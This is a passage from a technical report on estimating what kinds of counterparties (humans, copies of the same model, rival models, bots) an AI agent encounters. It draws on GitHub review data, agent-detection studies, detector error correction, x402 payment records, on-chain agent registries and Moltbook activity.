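Public records on GitHub show who responds to an agent's work. After a coding agent opens a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and their comments can determine whether the project accepts the change. The reviewers are partners unless the agent works for them.

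Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2,830,284 pull requests by coding agents from January 2024 to April 2026. At least one AI product reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the change reviewed 208,145, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some received both kinds of review. In the first quarter of 2025, there were only 40 same-product and 57 cross-product cases.

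Overall, agents appear to mostly meet agents from the same product, but GitHub's Copilot accounts for much of this. Same-product cases made up 95.7% of the AI-reviewed pull requests by Copilot, 54.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 0.5% of those by Claude Code, so an average over all products would be a poor guide to any one of them. Without Copilot, the overall share falls from 82% to 52%. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that same-product review may be part of an integrated workflow, so the vendor's choice of features may explain the figures better than any tendency of agents to meet.

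Two products may share a model, and one product may run several, so these figures don't directly measure what share of an agent's partners are copies of itself. The counts are also lower bounds, because the researchers excluded the 38% of candidate pull requests that lacked a reliable signature.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also covers human reviewers. It examines 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Of the 12,975 pull requests that received a review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% had only human reviewers and 31.1% had both. AI agents wrote 71.6% of the comments.

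To turn this into a partner mix, an estimator would have to assign each mixed case to whoever had the final say, which can't be determined from the comments. The human share is between 10% and 41%, depending on how those cases are assigned. The 61% of pull requests without any recorded review are a bigger problem, since a maintainer may read and accept a change without commenting. AI reviewers usually leave a comment, so counting comments overstates their share relative to maintainers.

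The choice of projects affects the count just as much. Duma and colleagues found that about 35% of agents' pull requests in popular projects received an AI review, four times the 8.8% that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found across GitHub.

Duma and colleagues also show the value of hand checks. In reviews of agents' work, they found automated reviewers using ordinary user accounts and removed 588 comments that had been wrongly labelled as human. They then used text rules to sort the remaining human comments by purpose. They checked 800 of these labels, drawn in equal numbers from each predicted category, and 96.5% were correct. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to AI agents, such as to fix a failed test. Someone who gives such instructions to the agent that wrote the change may be acting as its principal.

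### Whether helper agents count

Many agents now start other agents to do part of their work. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes two forms of this in Claude Code. Subagents handle delegated tasks within a single session. In an agent team, separate instances work in parallel under a lead and send each other messages. If all of these count as partners, an agent that never meets an outsider can have a partner mix made up mostly of its own copies.

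*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) reports figures from a 108,000-line program that a single developer built with Claude Code in 283 sessions. The log contains 2,801 human prompts, 1,197 invocations of helper agents and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own. Helpers make up 30% of the combined prompts and invocations (1,197 of 3,998). Counting turns instead of invocations raises the agents' share to 86% (16,522 of 19,323), but many of those turns are file searches and other tool calls that involve no second party. Some early files were lost, and the data on chains of agents cover only 31 days.

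Under the definitions used here, this project's log records no encounters with partners, because the prompts come from the principal and the helpers work for the same principal as the agent that started them. Neither 30% nor 86% is therefore the project's share of own copies.

Helpers may still be worth counting because their choices affect the result, and a helper that runs on the same model as the main agent may share its blind spots and approve its mistakes. Evaluators need a record of these contacts to study how errors spread among copies of a model.

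For a partner mix, though, it is better to leave helpers out. A test of the purchasing agent normally covers the whole system, including helpers, so the agent's score against each class of partner already reflects their effect. The developer can also change the number of helpers quickly, while the mix should describe the parties the agent will find in the market. A workable rule is to count a copy as a partner only if it acts for a different principal, and to report contacts with helpers separately. Under this rule, a subagent that compares prices for the manufacturer is part of the purchasing agent.

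### What logs leave out

A log covers only its owner's side of the market. Anthropic sees only traffic to its own models, and agents built on other models may work in different fields and meet different partners. The manufacturer sees its suppliers' messages but not the software that produced them. A model provider could in principle recognize when its model meets a copy of itself, because both agents' requests pass through its servers, but Anthropic can't yet reliably link the requests of even one customer's agent into a session.

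Partners may also conceal what they are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company can't force agents to identify themselves. Even if it offers separate interfaces for people and their agents, an undeclared agent can use the one meant for people. The interface a partner uses is therefore weak evidence of whether it is a person or an agent.

Logs can also include simulated partners, such as suppliers invented for a test run. Anthropic could not separate real use from tests and suspects that many of the riskiest actions in its sample came from security evaluations. An operator who tags test runs from the start can leave simulated partners out of the count.

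A new use has no deployment logs yet. Before the manufacturer launches its purchasing agent, the closest substitute is the purchasing department's old correspondence, which shows who the suppliers are and how they reply to human buyers. Suppliers may treat an agent differently, for instance by passing its enquiries to their own sales agents. A pilot with a few hundred real orders would show whether they do, but only for the suppliers that took part and the months in which it ran.

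## Identifying partners and correcting the count for errors

The evidence about a partner's class depends on which side of the encounter the estimator can observe. A supplier that runs a sales agent on its website can record its visitors' network connections, browsers and mouse movements. The manufacturer's purchasing agent usually sees only the supplier's offers, the text around them and how quickly they arrive. Most research on identifying agents uses data that a website can record, so a supplier can apply the methods directly. The manufacturer has to rely mainly on what suppliers declare and how they write.

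### Declared and signed identities

Some partners say what they are, in a user agent header or in a line at the end of an email. People rarely have a reason to pose as software, so a partner that declares itself automated probably is, although the name it gives may be false. A missing declaration is only weak evidence of what a partner is. The FP-Agent study by Wang and colleagues lists four browsing agents that don't sign their requests: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern.

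Under Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for bots, an operator publishes a public key at a standard web address, and its bot signs requests with the matching private key. A header in each request gives the public key's location so that the website can check the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes these parts in a September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026). The draft is not yet a standard. It replaced an earlier proposal by two individuals, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

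A valid signature identifies the bot's operator but not the model the bot runs on, so it can distinguish an agent's own copies from rival models only if the operator is known to use a single model. Operators can also choose which requests to sign.

### Fingerprints and behaviour

A site can still learn something about unsigned visitors. During the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a site agree on how to encrypt their connection, the browser sends a list of encryption methods that is a clue to the software and machine behind it. Request headers and browser fingerprints provide more clues, and scripts on the page can record the visitor's behaviour.

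Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. The four agents named above, along with ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Meta's Manus, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students supplied 546 runs. The researchers recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of visitors assigned to a class that really belong to it. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes.

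With browser features alone, the classifier scored 0.82. It often confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical browser fingerprints on a Mac. It scored 0.999 with behaviour alone, and perfectly with both. Every agent's pointer jumped straight from one click to the next. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes, Browser Use 5.3 and Skyvern 9.5. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

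The researchers then switched on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and sent the agents through the tasks again. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent because the researchers had trained it on these same agents. They also didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent systems (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Each agent system made 30 runs through seven test pages with features such as a button that appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of signal. The table gives each classifier's overall accuracy and its F1 scores for three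 of the classes.

| Signal | Accuracy | Humans | Gemini | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| TLS handshake and connection settings | 76.7% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four together | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Crawlers are missing from the last two rows because they don't run the scripts that record behaviour. Gemini has zeros because it connects to websites in almost the same way as Claude and ChatGPT. Browser Use stands out because 89% of its requests contain combinations of headers that no real browser would send.

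A website may need to recognize a visitor before the visit is over. Kang and colleagues combined all their signals and reached a macro F1 above 60% after three requests. This came mostly from network signals, because behavioural data takes longer to accumulate. In the FP-Agent study, the combined score levelled off after about a minute, while most agents finished a task within three minutes.

Neither study included scripted bots that drive a real browser. Skyvern's way of scrolling probably comes from Playwright, an automation library that ordinary scripts can also use, so a behavioural detector might well confuse a language model with a script. Behaviour also can't show who made the decisions if a person dictated the terms and an agent only filled in the form.

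Writing style is more useful to the purchasing agent because analyzing it requires only the supplier's messages. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, found that a sentence in one AI conference's 2024 peer reviews was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as a sentence in earlier reviews. But style distinguishes machine text from human text better than it distinguishes one model from another. A version of their method that used only GPT-3.5 text as its reference also detected text by GPT-4. To attribute a message to a particular model, an estimator would need sample negotiations from every candidate model and new samples after each release.

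### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

In both experiments, every visitor belonged to a class in the classifier's training data. A real site also receives agents that aren't in that data, and agents change with each release. Kang and colleagues didn't test later versions, and Wang and colleagues expect future agents to imitate people more closely.

The equipment may have made the task easier too. Wang and colleagues ran the local agents on three computers of their own, while the students used their own computers. Kang and colleagues instead recorded all the people on the researchers' laptop. In both studies, a classifier could succeed partly by recognizing the machine. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might give away the source, the F1 score for humans on TLS signals fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The combined score stayed perfect because the behavioural features alone already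 gave a perfect score. But those features included which test pages a visitor had opened. Four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, which gave the classifier a clue it would not have on an ordinary shop's website.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an unfamiliar task by training on two tasks and testing on the third. The F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task left out. With browser features added, the score stayed above 0.93, though the same computers appeared in training and testing.

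A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test with few people may still have a meaningful false-alarm rate. The FP-Agent test set contained roughly 109 human runs. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 109 independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The actual limit is somewhat higher because repeated runs by the same student aren't independent. For the 30 people in the other study, the limit is 9.5%.

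A detector's error rates can change in the field. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector of machine-written text to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing online. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its measured sensitivity also fell from 0.90 to 0.73 once the researchers removed test texts from the collection used to train it.

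The manufacturer can use this method by running its detector on supplier emails from 2021. Nearly every email flagged as machine-written will be a false alarm, and the emails come from the kind of supplier that the agent will meet. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires messages known to come from sales agents, such as those from suppliers who confirm that they use one.

### Correcting the count for one class

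Once the estimator knows a detector's error rates, the raw count can be corrected. Flagged encounters consist of true members that the detector caught and non-members that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

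and therefore

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of the purchasing agent's encounters as dealings with a language model, and its sensitivity is 0.80 (illustrative numbers).

| Specificity | Corrected share | Share of flags that are false |
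|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

With sensitivity at 0.80, lowering specificity from 0.98 to 0.95 would reduce the corrected share of encounters with language models from 3.8% to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 0.70 instead of 0.80, with specificity at 0.98, the corrected share would rise only from 3.8% to 4.4%.

This is because a rare class has few members to miss, while almost every other encounter could be wrongly flagged as one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often users see forbidden content. If the true share is 0.1% and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all flags are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply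 the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, correcting for errors reduced some shares much more than others. The correction lowered the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%, a drop of more than two thirds. An uncorrected partner mix will likewise tend to overstate the share of its rarest classes.

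The error rates are also estimates, and for a rare class their uncertainty can exceed all the other uncertainty in the corrected share. Suppose the detector wrongly flags four of 200 encounters with known humans. Its specificity is then 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.950 to 0.994, and the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 5.6%. If it wrongly flags 40 of 2,000 such encounters, the range for the corrected share narrows to between 3.0% and 4.5%. Testing the detector on more known humans may therefore help more than collecting more encounters.

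A full interval has to combine this uncertainty with the sampling error in the count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so with a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. Each round resamples the papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range that the calibration data allow, and applies the formula. For the purchasing agent, the estimator would resample suppliers instead of papers.

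The formula can also give a negative share, as the example does (−1.4%) with specificity at 0.94. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* sets such results to zero, which is reasonable when they are only slightly negative. A large negative value suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to the traffic being counted.

Error rates can also differ between channels. A detector might work well on long emails and poorly on one-line chat replies, so the estimator should correct each channel separately before weighting the results. Dobi and colleagues measure error rates on a random subsample of the traffic they are counting, which avoids much of the mismatch.

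The correction fails for a detector that barely distinguishes members from non-members. If sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, the detector flags both groups at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. Near that point, the formula magnifies small errors in the flagged share. On non-English text, the detector used by Visokay and colleagues had a sensitivity of only 0.36. If its specificity were 0.96, each percentage point of error in the flagged share would move the corrected share by about three points.

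A detector may also miss a class completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for transaction agents, describes a data set in which the judge reported no defects. Only independent human checks could then bound the true defect rate.

### Correcting five classes at once

With five classes, the estimator needs a table of confusion rates rather than just two error rates. For each true class, the table shows how often the detector assigns each label. The numbers below are illustrative.

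| True class | Labelled human | Labelled own copy | Labelled rival model | Labelled scripted bot | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Own copy | 10% | 45% | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Rival model | 10% | 40% | 45% | 3% | 2% |
| Scripted bot | 3% | 1% | 2% | 93% | 1% |
| Malicious actor | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 30% |

The one-class equation becomes five equations, one for each label:

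share with a label = sum over true classes of (true share of the class × rate at which the class receives that label).

The count gives the left-hand sides and the table gives the rates, so the five true shares are the only unknowns. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) calls this method adjusted classify and count.

Suppose the true mix is 70% humans, 5% copies of the agent, 5% rival models, 19% scripted bots and 1% malicious actors. The detector would report 68.6%, 5.2%, 6.1%, 18.7% and 1.4%, in the same order. Solving the equations with the unrounded figures gives the true mix exactly.

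Now suppose that, by chance, five encounters in a sample of 1,000 are labeled "own copy" instead of "rival model". The equations then give 15% own copies and −5% rival models. The detector assigns each label at nearly the same rate for both classes, so their rows in the table are almost identical and the calculation multiplies the error by 20. If the rows were identical, infinitely many mixes would fit the count equally well.

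According to *Unconfused ultraconservative multiclass algorithms* (2015), the equations have a unique solution if, in every row, the rate for the correct label exceeds all the others combined. In this table, the rows for own copies, rival models and malicious actors fail that test. A table that fails may still be solvable, as this one is, but the estimator should change a few labels and solve again to see how much the answer changes. Even with only three classes, *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) found many outliers among adjusted counts and suggests unstable adjustments as a possible cause.

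*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies for impossible results, including setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest. These make the answer look valid without adding information. In the example, rescaling would give about 14% own copies and no rival models, although the true share of each is 5%. Merging classes that the detector can't tell apart is safer. Own copies and rival models together make up 10% in both solutions, and data from another source, such as the models' market shares, might help divide that total.

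### Estimating the machine-written share without judging single texts

Estimating only the share of machine-written messages does not require deciding who wrote each one. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain word appears in 1% of human messages, 11% of machine-written ones, and 3% of a mixed collection. The collection is then 20% machine-written, because (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.2. This is the one-class correction again, with the word as a very weak detector (sensitivity 0.11, specificity 0.99).

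The original work by Liang and colleagues combines many such words. They took peer reviews written before ChatGPT as human reference texts, and had a language model review papers under the same instructions to obtain machine-written ones. In each set they counted how many sentences contained each adjective. From these counts they calculated two probabilities for every sentence in a new collection: P, that a human sentence would contain exactly those adjectives, and Q, the same for a machine-written sentence. If α is the machine-written share, the probability of seeing the sentence is

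(1 − α) × P + α × Q.

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable.

In tests on mixtures with a known machine-written share of up to 25%, the method's estimates were off by at most 2.4 percentage points. The best detector that judged individual texts was off by up to 11.2 points. In reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, the method attributed between 6.5% and 16.9% of sentences to substantial use of a language model. It found no significant rise in reviews for the Nature journals. For reviews from before ChatGPT, when the true share was almost certainly zero, it gave estimates between 1.6% and 2.4%, so it can't measure shares that small.

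The main drawback for partner counts is that the method measures wording. When Liang and colleagues had a model expand human outlines into full reviews, the estimates counted that text as machine-written, but light proofreading hardly changed the estimates. A sales representative who decides on a price and lets an AI assistant write the email would raise the machine-written share, although the partner is human. The method also counts sentences, so partners who write more sentences count for more.

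The reference texts also have to match the collection. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) used word frequencies from bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, to examine published biomedical papers. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compared a single reference for all papers with separate ones for each country and field, and ran both on papers from 2021 as a placebo test. The manufacturer could run the same test on old emails from each country where it buys.

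The most recent large estimate comes from an October 2026 study by Visokay and colleagues. They score individual pages with two detectors for English text, but use the scores only to estimate shares for groups of pages. The detectors work on different principles, and their false alarms on human pages overlapped about as often as expected by chance. The researchers left a third detector out of the estimate because it tended to miss the same texts as one of the others, so it added little independent evidence.

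After correction, an estimated 24% of web pages with enough text to analyse contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites, and it was highest among the least connected sites, which include those of many small businesses. The purchasing agent will therefore read a good deal of machine-written text on suppliers' websites, even where a person or a fixed price list sets the terms.

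## What agent marketplaces and agent-only platforms record

An operator who reads an agent's log sees one side of each encounter and has to infer the other. A platform where agents trade or talk to each other has an account for each side, and some platforms make their records public. One forum has recorded over 1.5 million registered agents, and one network has recorded 136.7 million payments. But accounts, payments and ratings cost almost nothing to create, and researchers who examined these counts found far fewer independent parties.

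### Registrations, calls, payments and ratings

A registration shows that somebody created an account for an agent, and may include a description of the agent and an address where other agents can reach it. A call record shows that one agent asked another to do something, a payment record shows that money moved between two accounts, and a rating is a score that one account gave another.

None of these corresponds exactly to an encounter. The purchasing agent might send a supplier's agent nine calls in one negotiation and then make a single payment. If the negotiation fails, it makes no payment, so payment records leave that encounter out. Suppose the agent closes 90% of its dealings with scripted shops and 45% of those with rival models. The ratio of scripted shops to rival models in the payment records will then be twice the ratio in all its dealings.

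Records of calls between agents would be the closest measure of encounters, but usually only the two agents involved can see a call. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose that agents publish only totals, in a format called OAT-Lite (Open Agent Telemetry – Lite). At the end of each hour or day, an agent would send the marketplace one record for each combination of agent called and task type. The record would give the number of calls, the number that succeeded, and sums for quality, response time, cost and safety problems. It would also identify the caller and the period, and it would be digitally signed and contain no prompts or replies. The agent that received the calls could confirm the number of calls, and the marketplace would audit 1% to 5% of the records at random.

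Such records would show how many of the purchasing agent's calls went to each supplier's agent. The format has no field for what those agents run on, so an estimator would have to find that out supplier by supplier.

Adding up the records would also overcount calls. In the detailed design, each total is a snapshot in which older calls count for less, with a half-life set between one and seven days. If an agent makes ten calls a day and the half-life is seven days, the daily snapshot settles at about 106 calls, because it still includes earlier calls at reduced weight. To recover the new calls, the estimator has to subtract 0.906 times yesterday's snapshot from today's.

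Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested their ranking method only in simulations. They expect some agents to cheat, for instance by calling each other repeatedly to look popular or by returning under a new name after a penalty. The marketplace would rank reliable reporters slightly higher to encourage reporting, but any ranking based on usage also gives agents a reason to invent calls, and payment records already show extensive faked activity.

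### How x402 payments work

Some agents pay through public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. The most widely used payment system of this kind, x402, takes its name from a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". A purchase works as follows:

1. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a set of price data.
2. The site answers with code 402 and its payment terms.
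3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer the price, usually in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the signed authorization to the blockchain and pays the network's processing fee, known as gas.
5. The money moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the site delivers the data.

Each completed transfer is a *settlement*. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) is a census of x402 settlements on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The ledger doesn't label payments as x402, so the researchers counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorization and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million.

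The dollar total depends heavily on that rule. All USDC transfers by signed authorization totaled $772 million in the same period. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such an authorization would give $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

### Why ordinary fraud signals fail

Public rankings favor services with many settlements, so a person can make a service look popular by setting up wallets that pay him over and over. This costs him almost nothing because the facilitator covers the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $356,000, with a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000.

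Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts, machine-like timing, high volume and groups of accounts funded from the same source. These signs help little here because the honest users are also bots. An agent that buys data at $0.001 per request may make thousands of identical payments at regular intervals. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, as a fraudster would.

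One remaining useful sign is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, since an honest seller has no reason to send the money it earns back to whoever funded its buyers.

To apply this test, Ling and colleagues traced the settlements, the deposits that had funded the paying wallets, and the transfers out of the receiving wallets. They joined wallets into a cluster if the same funder had supplied them and dealt with almost nobody else, or if their addresses shared an improbable pattern. A deposit from a currency exchange didn't count as a link, since exchanges fund many unrelated customers. They then put each settlement into one of three groups:

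- *fictitious*, if a wallet paid itself or if no money ever left the cluster;
- *internal*, if payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster but some money did leave it;
- *unattributed*, if the recipient was outside the payer's cluster or the payer belonged to no known cluster.

| Group | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% |
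| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets that paid almost only themselves made 27.1 million settlements, about a fifth of the total. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November 2025. In the largest internal cluster, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. The other 2% left the cluster, so Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious.

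The internal group is the hardest to interpret. It may include real dealings between customers of a company that manages their wallets, and Ling and colleagues don't claim that one person controls each cluster. For some clusters, the only evidence of a link is a shared funder. If all of those clusters consist of independent parties, fictitious and internal settlements make up 72% of the total instead of 85%.

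### Why the result is a range

Excluding fictitious settlements, at most $20.3 million changed hands between independent parties. Only $187,861, about 0.9% of that, demonstrably went to sellers that had no detected link to the payer and were listed in the main public catalogue of x402 services.

The ledger can't narrow this range because most of the unattributed money went to wallets outside the catalogue, which may belong to private services or to the payers themselves. Even $187,861 isn't strictly a minimum, because the test may have missed links between some payers and sellers.

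The number of independent parties shrinks in the same way. The 112 busiest paying wallets made more than half of all settlements, but when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, three operators accounted for more than half. Among sellers, the catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base led to 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10.

A later paper, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), skips this cleaning and counts wallets without grouping them by owner or checking whether the money came back. It reports 11.6 million x402 settlements on Base in a 30-day period ending in early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence of an active market with a broad base of sellers. Their count has about five sellers for every buyer, almost the reverse of the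 ratio Ling and colleagues found over their longer period, which was four paying wallets for every receiving one.

The ledger entry for a payment between two strangers still doesn't show whether either party is a language model, a script or a person. The timing of payments gives a hint about demand. For wallets with 50 or more settlements, Ling and colleagues measured how far the payment rate swung around its average over the day. The median swing was 79% for customers of catalogue services that belonged to no known cluster, compared with 8% for payers in the fictitious group and 12% for those in the internal group. The catalogue customers' payments therefore seem to follow people's waking hours, either because people make them directly or because agents make them at people's request.

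### Agent identities under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, also written EIP-8004, is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain so that strangers can look them up. Each registration creates a transferable identity, which should link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Other parties can attach ratings to the identity.

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 61.6% of the identities but only 2.2% of the ratings, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of the ratings. Of all the identities, 20,922 (5.4%) listed a service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call outside tools.

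Listing a service doesn't mean an agent is active. On Celo, a smaller network, 88% of identities listed an MCP service. But when Jin and colleagues sampled 188 wallets linked to such identities there, only 40% had sent a successful transaction since January. On BNB Smart Chain, where 1.5% of identities listed an MCP service, 91% of the sampled wallets had sent one.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, looked at the files for 173,473 identities registered on three networks by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, or roughly 7% overall. More than half of the Ethereum identities had no link to a file at all. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77% used one of just 50 texts.

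Even the totals disagree. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 identities on Base in May from registration events on the blockchain, while Jin and colleagues reported 40,591 in August using totals from a public registry service. A list of registrations would not normally shrink by a fifth in three months, so it is worth checking a service's totals against the underlying events.

Ratings don't reliably record encounters. A client is supposed to leave one after dealing with an agent, but anyone can rate any agent except their own without having dealt with it. The median cost of a rating is about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base as showing signs of coordination. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid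 rating left. Base's large share of all ratings is therefore weak evidence that agents there deal with each other more often.

Bulk registration more easily leads to the opposite error, counting too few owners. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half of that network's total. These could belong to a few owners or to many, because some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Grouping identities by their first holder would count what may be thousands of owners as one.

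### Who takes part in Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. People set up the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and the agents then post, comment and vote. For a time, agents there could also encounter posts written by people, because the forum's security was so poor that people could post directly from any agent's account.

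For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected the forum's posts and comments up to 6 October 2026. The forum had reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but only 184,909 accounts, about 12%, had posted or commented. The security company Wiz had earlier found the forum's database open to the public and traced the 1.5 million registrations to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each.

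Most of the activity came soon after the launch. Weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than 90%. An agent that joined in October could therefore meet at most about 12,000 active accounts in a week, less than 1% of all registered accounts.

Comment counts also overstate the number of real exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically only three deep, however many comments the post received. If an encounter on a forum requires at least one message from each side, many comments are not part of any encounter. Counting comments also gives too much weight to the busiest accounts. Four accounts posted almost a third of the forum's early comments.

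### Separating agents from their owners by timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out which accounts ran by themselves and which had a person directing them. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's settings told agents to check the forum no more than once every four hours. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may tell it to post at any moment. The method has four steps:

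1. Take every account with at least five posts. Ignore its comments, because agents can answer a mention at any time.
2. Measure the gaps between consecutive posts, leaving out gaps of less than one second, which are probably duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the *coefficient of variation*.
4. Classify the account as autonomous if the result is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and as unclear if it lies in between.

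For example, an account with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of 0.2 and counts as autonomous. Another with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap, but its coefficient is 1.5, so it counts as human-influenced.

Li collected two weeks of posts from January and February 2026. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to assess, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

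Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check relied on a shutdown. A security breach forced the forum offline, and every owner had to log in again afterward. If the method works, accounts that people actively direct should have returned first. In the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

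Four problems weaken this check. Every agent needed its owner to log in again, including those that otherwise ran by themselves. The 36.9% baseline doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports for all classified accounts. Li writes elsewhere in the paper that autonomous agents resumed posting before people returned, which contradicts the result. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

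The shutdown may have distorted the classification. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one long gap while the forum was offline, its coefficient of variation would be about 1.4 for a 44-hour gap and nearly 2 for a 68-hour gap. This perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing very short gaps but doesn't mention removing the one caused by the shutdown. If it stayed in, accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would look irregular whoever controlled them, which could explain why so many of the first accounts to return looked irregular.

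### Other weaknesses of the timing method

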